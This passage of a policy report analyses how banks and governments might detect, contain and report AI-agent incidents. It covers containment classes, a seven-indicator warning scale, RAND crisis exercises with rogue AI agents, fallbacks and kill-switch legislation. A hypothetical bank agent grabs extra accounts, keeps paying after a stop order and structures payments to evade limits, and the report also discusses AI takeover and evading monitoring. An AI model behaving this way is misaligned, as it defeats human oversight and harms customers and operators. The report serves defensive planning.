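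Somani and colleagues say that ordinary cybersecurity tools, such as firewalls and malware detection, are essential but may not be enough. They warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. This is a particular problem for banks, because a bank's AI agent controls significant resources from the first day.

Gruetzemacher concentrates on the response after detection, which has two stages. Containment stops the harm by cutting off what the system needs to operate, such as computing power or network connections. Neutralisation then removes the threat. Lifting containment too early "essentially resets the clock", because the system may have left dormant copies or may start again. At the bank, neutralisation would mean finding every account the agent opened and every program it wrote before anyone switches it back on.

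The framework sorts containment measures into three classes by how much they disrupt critical infrastructure. It also sets different measures for adversarial incidents than for accidents.

| Class | Adversarial incident | Accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0: little or no disruption to infrastructure | Closer monitoring and isolation of the system, up to a single facility | Automatic cut-offs and compulsory human checks |
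| 1: significant restrictions | Partial network shutdowns and denial of computing power, with international help | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators, and division of national networks |
| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Shutdown of critical infrastructure such as power, despite catastrophic side effects | Coordinated shutdowns across several countries |

Accidents call for circuit-breakers, such as trading halts, which act automatically and reset quickly. If an incident is adversarial, officials need to escalate instead, authorising deliberate steps at increasingly senior levels and keeping them in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. Gruetzemacher points out that operators could install circuit-breakers now with little political difficulty, whereas escalation needs the kind of authority that governments reserve for national security.

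The distinction is sensible, but the bank's officer would not know in the first ten minutes whether the cause was an accident or an adversary. It is probably safest to let a circuit-breaker stop the agent automatically, then treat the agent as an adversary when deciding whether to restart it. If the cause turns out to be an accident, such as a duplicated software update, the bank will have lost only a few hours.

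Under the framework, a broken circuit-breaker should also leave the system disconnected. This suits a trading agent, but in some places disconnection is itself dangerous. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, as designed. Their fuel still needed cooling, and three of them melted down after the tsunami knocked out the backup power. An agent that controls a chemical process in an explosives plant would similarly need a safe shutdown sequence, and equipment that can complete it without the agent.

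Gruetzemacher says Class 2 measures could cut off medical care, food and water for billions of people, and would reserve them for an imminent loss of human power. Officials should generally use a class of containment only when the incident threatens about as much damage as the containment would cause. As under the bank officer's similar rule, officials can act with less certainty when containment costs less. If a regional shutdown would cost $10 billion and prevent $12 billion of damage, they would need to be 83 per cent sure before ordering it. If stockpiles and backup power cut the cost to $2 billion, 17 per cent would be enough.

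This is the framework's best argument for resilience, meaning the ability to withstand and recover from disruption. Gruetzemacher proposes two kinds. One keeps containment possible, for example by letting people shut down power plants with physical controls that no software can override. The other reduces the harm that containment causes, starting by protecting supplies of food, medicines and electricity. Gruetzemacher presents these measures as more politically achievable than slowing AI development, but concedes that no state has acted on existing research into feeding people after a catastrophe, which suggests that resilience is also politically difficult. The framework's claim that resilience would also deter an AI system from attempting a takeover is speculative, and would apply only to a system that plans strategically and weighs its chances.

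### Five warning levels

An operator also needs to know when to prepare. The warning scale by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, which borrows a method that intelligence agencies use to track threats, is based on seven indicators:

- scheming, or the hidden pursuit of goals that differ from the operator's;
- manipulation of people, or coordination with other AI systems to get around human control;
- deception;
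- self-preserving behaviour, such as avoiding shutdown or hiding errors;
- unauthorised acquisition of resources, such as extra permissions;
- goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that works in training but is wrong elsewhere;
- drift, or gradual loss of good behaviour over time.

The scale has a baseline and five warning levels. The right-hand column below only illustrates how a bank might respond and is not part of the scale.

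| Level | Trigger | Possible response by a bank |
|---|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indicators in research, tests or real use | Keep normal limits |
| 1, low | Indicators only in research or controlled tests | Test its own agents for the same behaviour |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that find the same indicator | Narrow the permissions of similar agents |
| 3, high | A consistent pattern across deployments, two or more indicators in one system, or occasional oddities that become more frequent or sophisticated | Require approval for large payments |
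| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm; or systems that can operate outside their limits and undermine safety mechanisms | Switch the agents off and use the fallback |
| 5, emergency | Control has broken down, correction fails and harm occurs at scale; or a system pursues misaligned goals by itself, with effects that cascade through critical infrastructure | Cut connections and call in the authorities |

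The imaginary bank's agent opened a second account, which looks like unauthorised acquisition of resources. It kept paying after an order to stop, which looks like self-preservation, and it held each payment just below the limit, which could be deception. The case has three indicators and measurable harm. But it is unclear whether level 4 requires every condition in the first half of its definition or only one, so two analysts could place the same incident at different levels. If an attacker was directing the agent, the same signs would show a break-in and be weak evidence of the model's own goals.

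The incidents of summer 2026 are also hard to place on the scale, because they happened during controlled tests, which points to level 1, but harmed real companies, which fits level 2 or higher. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level. They warn that by level 4 such systems may already be in use at scale, and that at the highest levels there may be too little time between detection and containment. The scale is therefore most useful to an operator at levels 1 to 3, when narrowing an agent's permissions is still easy.

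### RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercises

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how people responded to a much worse case in an exercise. RAND ran the two-hour exercise four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. The 50 participants were 17 current or former US government officials and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. They played the senior members of the National Security Council, who advise the president, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

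In the first half, a cyberattack hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there were reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents. The agents were spreading through the world's networks and had begun to take over factories. They did not communicate, and their motives were unknown.

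The players' biggest difficulty in the first half was working out whether China or a rogue AI agent was behind the attack. They wanted to prepare for a conflict, perhaps around Taiwan, if it was China, but wanted China's help to lock down networks before the agent spread if it was a rogue AI. They saw little prospect of doing both. They found some measures that made sense in either case, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attack might have compromised.

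All four groups wanted to shut down the affected machines, but doubted that the government could. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable, which infrastructure to unplug first, or how much harm the shutdowns would do. Private companies, some of them foreign, made and ran many of the machines. In the second half, every group wanted to attack the rogue agents, but none was sure how. One group pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks needed to coordinate a response.

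Much of what they wanted would have had to exist before the crisis:

- a way to analyse an unfamiliar AI system quickly and trace its origin, perhaps with help from AI laboratories;
- arrangements with companies for shutting down particular systems, possibly with switches built into the hardware;
- backups for critical services such as finance, food and health care;
- communications that would still be trustworthy during the attack;
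- a private channel to China for this kind of emergency;
- plans for international cooperation and for informing the public.

They disagreed about the public's role. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country would need for its recovery.

The exercises don't show how likely such an attack is, because RAND wrote the attack into the scenario. They also don't show that the items on the list would have worked, since players in a crisis game will naturally ask for more tools. Smith and colleagues plan further runs in which some groups receive them. The exercises give stronger evidence of the gaps, because groups with quite different backgrounds all doubted that they could carry out a selective shutdown, which many response plans assume is possible.

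### Fallbacks and what they cost

In a Carnegie study, Pendleton and colleagues argue for building resilience now, because changing course will be difficult and extremely expensive once operators have rebuilt their work around AI. They argue that the hundreds of billions of dollars going into AI provide enough momentum to carry the extra cost of resilience, but that the "window of time is limited".

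For a bank, this comes down to three practical measures: manual fallback, varied suppliers and tested recovery.

Manual fallback can cover just the urgent part of a service. Suppose the bank makes 2,000 payments a day and a clerk needs six minutes to make one by hand. Making them all would take 25 clerks a full eight-hour day. But if only 100 payments are urgent, five clerks can finish them in two hours. The bank has to decide in advance which 100 those are. Geller (2026), in *Infrastructure security alliance tells CEOs to prioritize assets, test response and recovery*, reports similar advice from a trade group for infrastructure operators.

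Using different suppliers helps only if they do not rely on the same model or cloud service. If they do, a bank could lose both its main agent and its backup in one outage. The Dubai regulator's paper described this kind of hidden overlap.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *How AI Is Reshaping Enterprise Resiliency* distinguishes restoring a service from restoring trust in its decisions, and recommends drills for both. If a bank's payment agent has been altering records for three weeks, yesterday's backup will restore the false entries too. The bank needs older backups and a way to identify which entries the agent changed.

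The obvious objection to keeping a fallback is its cost. Suppose five trained clerks, a second supplier and regular drills cost the bank $1.5 million a year. In the earlier example, a fallback reduced the cost of stopping the agent from $100 million to $10 million, so it pays for itself if the bank has to stop its agent at least once every 60 years. That seems a good bargain, but a rival without a fallback saves $1.5 million a year and may not need to stop its agent for a long time. Clerks also lose their skill if they rarely make payments, so the bank has to give them real work, which reduces the savings from the agent.

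Pendleton and colleagues' point about investment does not fully answer this, because much of the money is going to AI companies and data centres, not to the banks and utilities that would have to keep the clerks. Regulators may have to require fallbacks, as they already require banks to hold capital. Industry groups are also pressing for government action. OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, which draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, makes 18 recommendations and proposes making resilience a central aim of US policy on AI security. The coalition represents companies that sell security for industrial equipment, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its advice may still be sound.

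### What the law requires

Suppose a bank's AI agent, built on a leading American developer's model, sends unintended payments and the bank permanently loses $300 million, but nobody is hurt or killed. The table shows whether the developer would have to report the incident under two state laws, the EU's code and two federal proposals.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Would the developer have to report the loss? |
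|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January | Probably not |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Probably not |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, and in use | Probably, within 15 days |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A bill before the US House | Yes, within 15 days, if the developer is large enough |
| SAFE AI Act | A discussion draft | Unclear, but it might have to pay compensation |

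Under SB 53, developers of the most advanced models have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's emergency office, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Financial harm alone counts only if it passes the law's $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe, so a repeat of Knight Capital's $460 million loss would not count even if an AI agent caused it. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also qualify if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but an agent that deceived only a bank would not meet that test.

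The RAISE Act, as amended in early 2026, uses very similar definitions but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours. It would therefore require an earlier report of a billion-dollar failure, but for the same reasons would not cover the $300 million one.

The EU Code of Practice sets no monetary threshold for reporting. Developers who sign it agree to report serious harm to property within 15 days, a death within 10, a serious cybersecurity breach within 5, and a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within 2. A loss of $300 million is serious, though a lawyer might argue that a purely financial loss is not harm to property. The two-day deadline would probably not apply if the bank was making payments again the next morning.

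The AI Kill Switch Act would apply most clearly. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would require developers to report incidents and be technically able to shut down, slow or suspend their most powerful systems, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* reports that it covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model whose training used more than $100 million of computing. These companies would have to report unintended conduct that kills ten or more people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. They would also have to report sabotage of a lawful shutdown order, concealment of a capability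 from monitoring, and any "loss-of-control scenario".

That last category could be very large. *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the bill defines it as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend. On a broad reading, this might include an agent that makes one large payment by mistake. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would write the detailed rules, which could narrow the category.

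The bill would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies. Roll Call reports maximum penalties of $20 million a day for defying such an order and $2 million a day for lacking a kill switch. According to PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act*, the bill is H.R. 9917 and was still in committee in late August.

The SAFE AI Act is at an earlier stage. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes it as a discussion draft that would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The unpaid banks could plausibly claim as third parties, but the bank that chose to run the agent might not be able to, since it is the developer's customer. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

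All five measures are aimed mainly at developers, but the bank would learn of the loss first and might not tell its supplier. Banking rules partly solve this problem. American banks must tell their regulator about a serious computer incident within 36 hours of deciding that one has occurred, and EU banks must report a major one within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. A banking regulator would probably hear about the $300 million before any AI regulator. But these rules do not ensure that other banks with the same model receive a warning.

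### Where to set the threshold

Aviation provides the best argument for a lower reporting threshold. In December 1974, a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The US government responded by creating a confidential system for reporting near misses, which still operates. If 50 banks use the same AI model, a report from the first one to lose $300 million could let the other 49 restrict their agents the same day.

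Lower thresholds also give a regulator evidence sooner. Suppose incidents become ten times rarer each time the cost goes up tenfold, and one above $1 billion happens every ten years. A regulator with a $1 billion threshold would see one case a decade. At $100 million it would see one a year, and at $10 million ten a year. If the causes are similar, it would learn much more from ten moderate failures than from a single disaster.

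The case against reporting is that reports take time to write and read, and large banks lose $100 million for many ordinary reasons. Staff may need weeks to establish whether the agent, an attacker or a bad instruction was at fault, so an early report may name the wrong cause. If detailed reports leak, attackers can use them to find weaknesses. Companies that fear lawsuits or a forced shutdown may write as little as possible, which is why the aviation system gives people who report incidents some protection from penalties.

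A weakness of the Kill Switch Act is that developers may avoid reporting incidents for fear of a shutdown. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) explains that Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after a covered incident, and raises the problem of business continuity. The kinds of event that developers must report could therefore also lead to a shutdown order. If one bank lost $100 million, the department might gain the power to switch off a model that 49 other banks depend on, some of which have no clerks who could take over. The department would presumably hesitate, but developers would still have a reason to argue that an incident did not qualify.

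Congress could avoid this by setting separate thresholds for reports and shutdown orders. Reporting takes little effort and may prevent the next failure, so the reporting threshold could be $100 million or less, and the details could be kept confidential. A shutdown order can do great harm, so it should require evidence that the danger is continuing and that the operator cannot stop the system alone. In the $300 million case, the developer would have to file a report, but if the bank had already stopped its agent, the government would have no reason to shut down other operators' agents.
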